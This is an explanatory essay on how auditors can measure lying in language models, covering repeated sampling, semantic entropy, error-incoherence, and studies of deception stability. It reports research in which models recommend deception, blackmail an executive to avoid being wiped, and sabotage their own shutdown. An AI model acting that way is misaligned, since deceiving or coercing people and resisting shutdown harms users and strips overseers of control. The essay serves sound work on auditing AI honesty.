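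An auditor can instead copy the conversation and continue each copy separately. *Lying to Win* (2026) does this with 20 Questions, asking about a different remaining object in each copy and counting the model as deceptive if it denies them all. The paper attributes differences between the copies to the model's own choice rather than to noise, but a model with no object in mind could easily fail this test. Suppose four objects remain and the model independently says yes to each with probability one in four. It will deny all four in 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of games without any plan to deceive. The test is sounder when the copied reasoning already names an object, because denying that object contradicts the reasoning.

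The game is a poor analogy for questions about well-known facts, because training stores those facts in the AI system's weights. It better fits questions about a plan or motive that the system never wrote down.

### Matching the rule to the claim

An auditor with a verdict on each draw still has to combine them, and the right way depends on the claim.

| Claim | Rule for combining draws | What the result leaves out |
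|---|---|---|
| "The model has lied" | At least one draw is a lie | How often it lies, and how many draws the auditor needed |
| "The model usually lies on this question" | More than half the draws are lies | Whether it lies in 51% or 99% of draws; below half, any lies at all |
| "The model lies at rate r" | Mean over draws and questions | Whether the lies fall on a few questions or on all of them |
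| "The model lies no more than r" | Upper confidence bound on the rate | How far below r the rate may be, and what happens under untested conditions |
| "The model lies more than model B" | Difference between the two rates on the same questions | How often either model lies, and on which questions each is worse |

One lie is enough to support the claim that a model has lied, but that claim is also the easiest to get wrong. If a judge mislabels 1% of honest answers as lies, a completely honest model has about a 10% chance of being falsely accused at least once in ten draws. Rereading the suspect answer is a better safeguard than taking more draws, which would add chances for a mistake.

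A mean depends on what the auditor counts. Evans and colleagues warn that dividing falsehoods by the total number of claims would reward a system for adding obvious truths. An ordinary mean can also let small inaccuracies outweigh a serious lie. They suggest scoring each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1 and measuring its falsehood as

(1 − accuracy)^a

With a = 1, five slightly inaccurate claims, each scoring 0.8, count as much as one outright falsehood. With a = 3, the five add up to 0.04, while the outright falsehood still counts as 1.

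### Two models with the same lie rate

Suppose an auditor asks two models the same 100 questions and samples ten answers per question from each. Model A lies in all ten answers to 10 of the questions and never lies on the other 90. Model B lies in one of its ten answers to every question. Each model lies in 100 of its 1,000 answers.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all draws | 10% | 10% |
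| Questions on which most draws are lies | 10% | 0% |
| Questions with at least one lie in ten draws | 10% | 100% |

All six figures are correct. B looks perfectly honest under the majority rule and very dishonest under the any-of-ten rule. The two models have the same mean lie rate, but A's rate is 90 points higher than B's on 10 questions and 10 points lower on the other 90.

B's 100% depends on the assumption of exactly one lie per question. If every draw independently had a 10% chance of being a lie, ten draws would include at least one lie on about 65 of the 100 questions, and 100 draws would include one on nearly all of them. A's figure would stay at 10% however many draws the auditor took.

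A user who asks one randomly chosen question has a 10% chance of hearing a lie from either model. Over ten different questions, the chance of hearing at least one lie is also similar, at 67% with A and 65% with B. If the user asks the same question twice, B's answers disagree 18% of the time, and the user can then see that something is wrong. A repeats the same lie, so asking again doesn't help the user detect it.

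The two models also lie to different people. If the ten questions A lies on all concern product safety, it lies to everyone who asks about safety and to no one else. If half of all users ask about safety, A lies to half of all users, while B still lies to one in ten. The mean of 10% describes A's users only if they ask all 100 questions equally often.

### Does a majority vote describe anything people use?

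An ordinary chatbot sends each user one draw, so a majority vote doesn't describe its behavior. In the earlier example of the failed safety test, the model lies in 40% of draws at a temperature of 1. Under the majority rule, the model doesn't count as lying on that question, although two users in five get a lie. Evans and colleagues propose two measures that don't involve a majority vote: how often a system states negligent falsehoods on average, and how bad they are in the worst case.

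An operator could build a service that takes five draws and returns the most common answer. If all false answers to a question make the same claim and each draw of model B has an independent 10% chance of being false, the service would give a false answer about 0.9% of the time. With model A, the rate would stay at 10%. On a question where a model lies in 60% of draws, voting would raise the rate to 68%. To audit such a service, the auditor should treat each answer it returns as one draw, repeat the whole process, and report the mean. If users reach the model directly, the auditor should not vote on its draws, because those users receive single draws.

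Majority votes are useful elsewhere in an audit, when several judges classify the same saved answer. The vote can cancel some of their mistakes because they are all judging one fixed statement. Ten draws from the model are ten different statements, so a majority of honest answers doesn't show that a lie among them was a mistake.

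## Whether inconsistent falsehoods are errors or lies

Suppose an auditor asks a model ten times whether a product passed its safety test. The model's system prompt includes the fact that the product failed, but in three answers the model claims it passed. The developer replies that the model must have been guessing, because a lying model would have given the same answer every time.

This defence treats variation as a sign of ignorance. To judge how good a sign it is, the auditor has to know how often lies vary, as well as how often errors do. Suppose the auditor initially thinks that a false answer is equally likely to be an error or a lie, and that 80% of errors and 40% of lies change between draws. A falsehood that changes then has a 33% chance of being a lie, since 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) is a third. If only 4% of lies changed, the chance would be about 5%.

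### Semantic entropy

The link between variation and guessing comes largely from research on made-up facts. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) called a claim a "confabulation" if it was both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depended on irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D.

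Their method measures how much the meaning of the answers varies, ignoring differences in wording. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model checks. "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group when the question is about the capital of France.
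3. Compute the entropy over the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

The formula is

SE = − sum_c P(c) × ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. If the auditor can't see the model's token probabilities, the share of sampled answers in each group serves as an estimate. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of eight to two gives 0.50, an even split gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

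Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts wrong answers, using older models such as LLaMA 2. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance performance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, while entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691. Some of semantic entropy's mistakes came from the grouping. In one case, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups, so the model looked uncertain about a date it had right.

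A more serious limitation for an honesty audit is that the formula doesn't account for which group of answers is true. Eight true answers and two false ones have the same entropy as two true answers and eight false ones. The entropy also doesn't show what the model knows or why it answered as it did.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from three other causes of false answers: misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. But their test for confabulation uses only the model's behaviour. The three answers about the safety test are false and change with the seed, so they would count as confabulations even if the model had lied. An auditor has to rule out lying on other grounds before treating high semantic entropy as evidence of a guess.

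### How temperature and the number of draws change the estimate

Semantic entropy also depends on the sampling settings. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time at T = 1, its entropy is 0.50 at that temperature, but 0.22 at T = 0.5 and 0.64 at T = 2. An auditor who treated anything above 0.4 as guessing would conclude that the same model was guessing at T = 1 but not at T = 0.5.

Researchers disagree about how much temperature matters for detecting errors. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which introduced the method, found that a temperature of 0.5 worked best on two sets of questions and suggested that this might hold generally. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and didn't find the method particularly sensitive to how they sampled. *Monte Carlo Temperature* (Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures across several models and datasets and found that none was best everywhere.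 The best temperature for Falcon-40B was 0.6 on trivia and 0.3 on mathematical word problems, while for the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct it was 1.0 on the same trivia.

Later results are just as mixed. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), one performance score for semantic entropy rose from 0.548 at T = 0.3 to 0.773 at T = 1.4. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), the AUROC for a small Llama model barely changed, from 0.816 at T = 0.6 to 0.821 at T = 1. The second test covered a much narrower temperature range, which may explain part of the difference. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that higher temperatures generally produced more varied meanings without consistently improving detection, because some of the added variety was unrelated to errors.

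Cecere and colleagues' solution was to draw each of five answers at a different temperature between 0.1 and 1. On average, this came within 3.77% of the best setting for each case, compared with 5.34% for a single temperature chosen because it worked well elsewhere. The gain is small. The approach suits error detection better than lie counting because a lie rate pooled over five temperatures doesn't describe any setting that users get.

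The measured entropy also depends on the number of draws. Five answers can form at most five groups, which caps the entropy at ln 5, or 1.61, however uncertain the model is. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured the entropy of GPT-4o's answers to 175 programming problems. It rose from 1.22 with five draws to 2.23 with 30, then grew much more slowly. An auditor therefore can't directly compare entropies from audits that used different numbers of draws.

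### Falsehoods that never change

A model that repeats the same falsehood every time may be sincerely repeating a misconception it learned, so treating consistency as proof of lying is no safer than the developer's argument.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 random draws at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent. So as models improve, a growing share of their errors has the same meaning on every draw.

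Semantic entropy can't find self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, since 15 identical wrong answers have the lowest possible entropy. Scores can fall below 0.5 because the correct answers in the comparison sometimes vary a little, which makes them look less certain than the errors.

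*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of error. Consistency across five draws per question separated true answers from errors with little basis in what the model had learned about the subject (AUROC about 0.84), but it did much worse on errors that grew out of learned associations (about 0.62). The paper's explanation is that the model produces errors of the latter kind by much the same process of recall as it uses for facts, so it repeats them almost as consistently as true answers.

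Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may be the cause. They also found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a self-consistent error. Widespread misconceptions should produce more overlap, although the Llama model is five times larger and may have learned more of the right answers. Comparing models can still help an auditor. If several unrelated models repeat a falsehood, a common misconception is a likely explanation. The auditor has more reason to look further when only one company's model repeats a falsehood that flatters the company.

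### Falsehoods that a rewording corrects

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, to mean an error that persists however the question is asked. If any equivalent wording, instruction or decoding setting produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name refers to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah.

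Farquhar and colleagues attribute changing answers to a lack of knowledge, whereas Kim and colleagues take one correct answer as a sign that the model has access to the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. If Kim and colleagues are right, the defence that the model was guessing becomes much weaker. A model that can produce the truth meets one of the conditions for lying, though it may still have made an honest mistake.

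But a single correct answer can be luck. For the semantic illusions, the median share of rewordings that produced a correct answer was only 17% for Gemma 3 12B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. These questions were open-ended, so lucky correct answers were less likely. On yes-or-no questions, a model guessing at random would have a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten rewordings, so nearly every answer it guessed at would count as accessible knowledge. An honesty auditor needs a stricter standard, such as a correct answer in almost every neutral draw.

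Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels. They also tried telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Among wrongly answered questions, this instruction cut confabulations, in their sense, from 36% to 4% and raised expressions of uncertainty from 2% to 32%. These figures exaggerate the shift, because a single admission under any wording moved a question into the uncertain group. Even so, many errors that had survived every rewording came from models that would admit doubt when invited to. A model can evidently guess and be wrong every time, so an auditor who never gives it the option of saying "I don't know" may mistake its guesses for firm beliefs. Offering that option isn't conclusive either, because a model can also claim ignorance to hide a fact.

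Another approach is to establish what the model knows first. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether three small models consistently answered a direct question correctly, then asked for the same fact in other harmless ways. Sometimes the models gave a wrong answer with high certainty despite knowing the right one, at reported rates of 9% to 43%. The paper describes errors made despite knowledge as "dishonest", but the prompts gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, so these errors aren't necessarily lies, even when the model is highly certain.

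In their test with chains of contacts, Wu and colleagues looked for models that got the long question wrong and the short one right. They didn't measure the reverse pattern because they took it as a sign of random guessing. But a model that guessed on both questions would show each pattern 25% of the time, so measuring the reverse pattern would help show how much of the "deception" could be chance.

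### Bias and variance in AI failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a broader question about failures of all kinds: do AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by behaving erratically? They answered it with a standard tool from statistics, which splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around their average. Bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too high have only bias. Scales that are right on average but jump about have only variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as

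error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

They collected at least 30 draws per question from mid-2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems that agents solved with tools, and safety questions about topics such as self-preservation. For the science and general knowledge questions, they took three draws with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance they measured on those questions includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as the random choice of tokens.

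In all three types of task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every draw. The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest ones.

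Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for agents, because their actions can't always be undone.

These results make the developer's defence sound more plausible, since a model's failures on long tasks seem to vary a lot. But in the safety questions, models reported their own inclinations, and nobody checked whether those reports were lies.

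### Why a rare lie always looks incoherent

Suppose a judge scores each draw as 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer. The ideal score is 0. If the model lies on a question with probability q, then under squared error:

- error: the average squared score, which is q, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0
- bias²: the squared distance of the average score from 0, which is q²
- variance: the rest, which is q − q², or q(1 − q)
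- error-incoherence: q(1 − q)/q = 1 − q

The formula that Hägele and colleagues use for programming tasks gives the same result for a single software test that the model's code fails with probability q.

For a single question, error-incoherence equals 1 minus the lie rate. A model that lies in 1% of draws scores 0.99, whether those lies were random slips or responses to an opportunity in those draws. A high score therefore isn't evidence that a rare lie was accidental, because every rare lie gets a high score.

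For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors. This gives

1 − (sum of q²)/(sum of q)

Model A, which always lies on 10 of 100 questions, scores 0, while model B, which lies 10% of the time on all 100, scores 0.9. Both have an average lie rate of 10%. If training halved B's lie rate to 5%, its score would rise to 0.95, so B would look more incoherent after becoming more honest. The measure is still useful for comparing models with equal lie rates, because it shows whether the lies are concentrated on a few questions.

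The auditor needs to sample each question repeatedly to measure how much the model's answers vary. With one draw per question, the measured variance is always zero, so every lie looks systematic.

For multiple-choice questions, the main results in *The Hot Mess of AI* use KL divergence instead of squared error. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Hägele and colleagues asked the leading models for a probability for each option, so the 1 − q rule doesn't apply exactly to those figures. They report qualitatively similar results with every measure of error they tried.

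For plain yes-or-no verdicts, switching to KL divergence makes the problem worse. The formula then requires the logarithm of zero, which Hägele and colleagues avoid by adding a tiny constant to each probability. With their constant, the two versions compare as follows.

| Lie rate on a question | Error-incoherence, squared error | Error-incoherence, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | about 1 |
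| 10% | 0.90 | about 1 |
| 40% | 0.60 | about 1 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Under KL divergence, even a model that lied in 40% of draws would appear to have almost no systematic tendency to lie.

### The dispute over the paper

Critics objected first to the word "incoherence" in the paper's original version. In ordinary language, an incoherent agent can't follow a plan consistently. Under the paper's definition, a highly capable model that almost never fails could be very incoherent, and a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. The researchers accepted that the term had caused confusion and changed it to "error-incoherence". They explained that it describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many errors the model makes or how consistent the model is when it succeeds.

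Hägele and colleagues also softened some conclusions. Critics had complained that the paper stressed the cases in which larger models were less coherent, although size had no effect or the opposite effect in many experiments. In the revised abstract, Hägele and colleagues write that the effect of size depends on the experiment. In their revised blog post, they call the results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

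Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain why their errors vary more when they reason longer. Hägele and colleagues tried to control for this by splitting the draws for each question at the median length. The longer half was still more incoherent, with similar accuracy. One critic replied that a long argument can make more answer options look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern may reflect the questions more than the models.

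The control is also hard to apply to lying. For a yes-or-no verdict under squared error, two groups of draws with the same lie rate on every question must have the same error-incoherence, because a question with lie rate q always has an error-incoherence of 1 − q. A difference can appear only if the lies are distributed differently across the questions. An auditor who found a difference would learn which questions the model lies on when it reasons for longer, but not whether it meant to lie.

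The most important objection here is that the paper rules out deceptive models by assumption. One of the researchers answered that a deceptive model fits the framework easily, since it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want, and this would show up as bias. That is true of a model that deceives at every opportunity, but not of one that deceives in 1% of draws, which would score 0.99 under squared error. A model could also vary its behaviour on purpose, so variance doesn't prove that its falsehoods are errors.

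Hägele and colleagues limit their claim because they believe the training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for the tasks they tested. They expect bias to dominate as models become more capable if developers reward the wrong thing. If training rewarded pleasing falsehoods, for example, a model's lies might become more consistent over time.

Another criticism is that a single number pools failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of a fact it read thousands of tokens earlier, fail to look up something it could easily have checked, or have the fact it needs and still act badly. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an open problem.

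These causes call for different tests. In the safety test example, the auditor can repeat just before the question that the product failed, then draw another set of answers. If the false answers disappear, the model had probably lost track of the fact, although the reminder might also have discouraged it from lying. If the model still claims in three draws out of ten that the product passed, the developer can no longer plausibly say that the model lacked the information.

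## Whether deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones

The developer in the safety test example argued that a lying model would give the same answer every time. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion. It reports that deceptive answers change more easily than honest ones, and calls deception "metastable", a physics term for a state that lasts only until something disturbs it. If this is right, an auditor who sees an answer change between draws has some reason to suspect deception.

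### What the experiment measured

The researchers wrote a set of social dilemmas called DoubleBind. In one, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced. The user can correct the manager or accept the praise, and telling the truth means losing a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The researchers also added similar costs to dilemmas about honesty from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas. In one of these, a player in an online match finds a bug that would guarantee victory.

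The model chooses option A or B, either immediately or after writing out some reasoning. The tests covered Gemini 3 Flash and six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often as the downside of honesty grew. Reasoning made them more likely to choose the honest option.

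This measures whether a model recommends deception, which is different from lying. A model that advises the user to accept the praise hasn't told the user anything false, and its advice may be sincere. Yuan and colleagues chose the measure because it is easy to control, and they accept that it doesn't capture what a model would do itself under stress. The human labelers used "deceptive" broadly. For example, they counted it as deceptive to advise a pregnant woman in a conservative community to conceal her pregnancy.

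Yuan and colleagues tested stability in three ways:

- Resampling: they drew five reasoning traces per scenario at a temperature of 1, grouped the scenarios by the first recommendation, and checked how often the other four differed from it.
- Paraphrase: they changed the wording and punctuation of the scenario, and sometimes the order of the options.
- Activation noise: they added small random numbers to the model's internal activity at every step of its reasoning.

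Deceptive recommendations flipped more often than honest ones in all three tests. The paper gives the flip rates only in a bar chart, without exact numbers, but it describes the rate for honest answers as very low and says a substantial portion of the deceptive answers flipped.

### How rarity produces the same pattern

These flip rates aren't corrected for how rare deceptive answers are, and rarity alone would make deceptive answers flip more.

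Suppose a model faces 1,000 scenarios. It always recommends honesty in 700, always recommends deception in 100, and picks either option with equal probability in the other 200. Deception then makes up 20% of its answers, and nothing about deception itself makes an answer less stable.

On the first draw, the model gives about 200 deceptive answers, 100 from the scenarios where it always deceives and 100 from the even scenarios. On a second draw, half of the deceptive answers from the even scenarios change, so 50 of the 200 deceptive answers flip, or 25%. The first draw also gives 800 honest answers, of which 100 come from the even scenarios. Half of those 100 change too, so 50 of the 800 honest answers flip, or about 6%. The same number of answers flip in each direction, but the deceptive flip rate is four times as high because there are fewer deceptive answers on the first draw.

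This holds for any mix of scenarios. If scenario i produces a deceptive answer with probability p_i, and E stands for the average over scenarios, then the chance that two independent draws go from deceptive to honest is E[p(1 − p)]. The chance that they go from honest to deceptive is the same. Dividing by the share of first answers in each group gives

flip rate of deceptive answers = E[p(1 − p)] / E[p]

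flip rate of honest answers = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

The ratio between them is E[1 − p]/E[p], the number of honest answers per deceptive one. With 20% deception, it is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

| Mix of scenarios, all with 20% deception | Deceptive answers that flip | Honest answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario at 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Half at 40%, half at 0% | 60% | 15% |
| 700 always honest, 100 always deceptive, 200 even | 25% | 6% |
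| 800 always honest, 200 always deceptive | 0% | 0% |

If the draws are independent and come from the same prompt, every resampling experiment will give the same ratio, apart from sampling error. A model that recommended deception 80% of the time would show the reverse pattern, and by the same reasoning its honest answers would look metastable. The ratio is exact when the flip rate is the share of later draws that differ. If a scenario counted as flipped whenever any of the four later draws differed, the ratio would depend on the mix of scenarios.

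The paper's figures fit this explanation. The 80% share of honest answers comes from models answering without reasoning. The resampling test used reasoning, which made the models more honest, so the expected ratio between the bars is probably above 4. At 10% deception it would be 9. Models that mostly recommend honesty should therefore show a large gap between the bars. Evidence of a further effect would require each model's bars to depart from the ratio predicted by its own share of deceptive answers, and plain resampling can't produce such a departure.

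Yuan and colleagues could reply that this is close to what they mean. They explain that honesty occupies a larger region of the space of possible answers, and more samples would fall in a larger region. But then the resampling test only confirms that honest answers are more common, which they already knew from counting them.

*The Surprising Link Between AI Reasoning and Honesty*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, gives business leaders the stronger reading, saying that if deceptive outputs are less stable, "system design can exploit that fact". An auditor can learn less from a flip. In the example, two draws disagree in 100 of the 1,000 scenarios, with one honest answer and one deceptive answer each time. Those scenarios are worth sampling further, but looking for disagreement misses the 100 scenarios in which the model recommends deception every time.

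### Which of the other tests escape the objection

Paraphrasing the prompt mostly doesn't change this. If the original wording is no more likely to produce deception than the paraphrases, the two wordings are like two random draws, and the same arithmetic applies. Counting the flips in each direction, instead of dividing them by the size of each group, would reveal a real shift towards honesty. The example has 50 flips each way. If rewording instead turned 90 deceptive answers honest and 50 honest answers deceptive, the number of deceptive answers would fall by 40, which rarity couldn't explain.

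Adding noise to a model's activations is a different intervention from resampling its answers, and it could in principle make the model more honest. But Yuan and colleagues again grouped the results by the original answer, and noise that changed individual answers without changing the total number of deceptive ones would also flip a larger share of deceptive answers than honest ones. Comparing that total with and without noise would show whether the noise made the model more honest.

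When the model answered without reasoning, the noise had no significant effect in most cases. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noise from a single step is too small to matter and has to build up over many steps. Another explanation is that noise during reasoning changes some early words, and the model then writes a different trace, much as it would with a new random seed.

Their interpolation test avoids the base-rate objection because it uses equal numbers of honest and deceptive pairs. For each pair, they took two reasoning traces that ended in the same recommendation and recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, just before it named its choice. They then moved in small steps from one hidden state to the other, checking at each step whether the probability of that recommendation stayed above 50%. If it didn't, the path had left the region that produces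 the recommendation. They repeated the test with noise scaled to the size of the hidden states.

| Model | Honest paths that held | Deceptive paths that held | Honest, with noise | Deceptive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

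The difference in stability between honest and deceptive answers is large for Olmo 3 7B and clear for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen and Gemma 3 4B show no difference without noise. With noise, Qwen's gap is 172 paths against 164, out of 192 each, or only about 1.2 standard errors. Gemma 3 4B showed a clearer gap when the researchers doubled the noise, with 82% of honest paths and 73% of deceptive ones holding.

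In the two models with large gaps, the deceptive hidden states were also less similar to one another than the honest ones. The paths between deceptive states were therefore longer, which may account for some of the failures. The test supports the conclusion that some models' deceptive recommendations are more scattered than their honest ones. It doesn't show that a deceptive answer is about to turn into an honest one. The test also concerns advice on dilemmas, so nobody knows whether lies are scattered in the same way.

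Yuan and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning after every sentence and asked for an immediate answer. They compared equal numbers of traces that switched from honesty to deception and from deception to honesty, and found that the model stayed with the honest option for longer stretches. Balancing the traces removes the simplest form of the objection. However, honest and deceptive stretches alternate, so a trace contains almost the same number of each. Longer honest stretches therefore mean that the model favoured honesty after more sentences, so this result again reflects how common each answer is.

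### Where a trace turns deceptive

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the moment when a model becomes likely to deceive. They put four open-weight reasoning models in five situations where deception gives an advantage, including a card game, a used-car sale and a negotiation over a job offer, but did not tell them to deceive. A program could label each outcome because it had access to the hidden facts, such as which cards the model had played. They sampled each situation until they had one honest and one deceptive trace.

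They then kept the first few sentences of a trace, let the model write the rest 50 times, and counted the deceptive outcomes. Repeating this at later sentences gives a curve of how the likelihood of deception changes as the reasoning proceeds. They recorded a commitment juncture wherever the rate rose or fell by more than 30 points from one sentence to the next.

If honesty were the stable default in every model, sharp turns should appear in most deceptive traces and few honest ones. R1-Distill Qwen 7B fits this pattern, but the other models fit it less well or not at all.

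| Model | Deceptive traces with a sharp turn to deception | Honest traces with a sharp turn to honesty |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen 7B | 58.2% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 40.6% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 14B | 26.1% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 71.0% |

Whether deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones depends on the situation as much as on the model. When R1-Distill Llama 8B guided someone through a maze, 50.4% of its deceptive traces and 13.4% of its honest ones had a sharp turn. In the job negotiation, 4.1% of its deceptive traces and 71.0% of its honest ones had one.

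Base rates could also explain much of this. If a model starts with an 85% chance of deceiving, no sentence can raise that probability by 30 points, but it has to fall by all 85 over the course of an honest trace. The rarer outcome in a situation will tend to require a sharper change in probability. The labels also vary in quality. In the maze, any advice that isn't on a shortest path counts as deceptive, so a model that is bad at mazes looks dishonest.

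### Testing whether a stated reason matters

Researchers can also test a model's motives by continuing its reasoning trace from a chosen sentence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a well-known scenario from Anthropic's research, in which a model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns that the chief technology officer, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at five o'clock. Some models blackmail Kyle, and their reasoning often includes statements such as "My primary goal is survival," which readers naturally take as the motive.

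For each of four open-weight reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail. They had the model continue 100 times from just before each sentence in a trace. They then compared the outcomes when the sentence was present with those when the model wrote something different in its place.

The comparison has a weakness, because a model that loses a sentence often makes the same point again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore measured how hard an idea is to remove, which they call its resilience:

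1. Go back to the point before the sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, go back to the point before that sentence and repeat. Otherwise stop.

The resilience score is the number of times the idea came back. In all four models, statements about self-preservation had the lowest scores of any category, roughly one to four.

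The blackmail experiment measured the effect of removing an idea using only continuations in which the idea never came back. Removing self-preservation statements changed the distribution of outcomes by a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If the chance of blackmail had been near 50%, that would be a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding self-preservation statements to the reasoning also made almost no difference. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects, which is less surprising because a model that proposes threatening Kyle has already mostly decided what to do.

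Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim it rules out self-preservation. The model's internal activity may represent a goal that its text leaves out. The motive could also come from the prompt, which tells Alex to consider what the situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". That instruction stays in place however many sentences the researchers remove. To test the motive itself, an auditor would also have to run the scenario without the threat of a wipe. Because every trace had ended in blackmail, there may have been points where the model would have chosen it whatever the next sentence was.

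The result still shows that a sentence can come just before a decision, and sound like the reason for it, without having much effect on it. In another of their experiments, Qwen3 8B screened résumés, and the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time. The sentence's own effect was very small because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer.

Sometimes no single sentence in a reasoning trace is responsible for the answer, so an auditor looking for one false step wouldn't find it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt that had no hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with a gradual rise.

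The effect of editing a transcript also depends on where the inserted sentences come from. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point in the transcript had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. An auditor who writes and inserts an appeal to ethics and sees no change could wrongly conclude that the model's decision was fixed.

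### What an auditor can claim from one transcript

Auditors often publish a single striking transcript because readers understand it at once. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the evidence has to match the claim. They distinguish claims about what a model does, what its behaviour causes and why it behaves that way, and say that claims about intent need experiments that intervene on the supposed cause. Their example is a report that some models sabotaged their own shutdown. Later tests traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

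For lies, the match looks roughly like this.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can tell this lie under these conditions | One authentic transcript, and evidence of what the model believed |
| It tells the lie at a certain rate | Many fresh answers to the same prompt |
| It had become likely to lie by a certain sentence | Continuations from before and after that sentence |
| The reason it stated contributed to the lie | Continuations with that reason, and others in which it never appears |
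| It lied to avoid being shut down | All of the above, and the same prompt without the threat |

One transcript is enough for the claim in the top row, and Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and further investigation. A truthful rerun by the developer doesn't refute that claim, as the cases caused by rounding showed. It also doesn't show that the lie was fragile, because an auditor who selects a transcript because it contains a lie should expect most reruns to look more honest.

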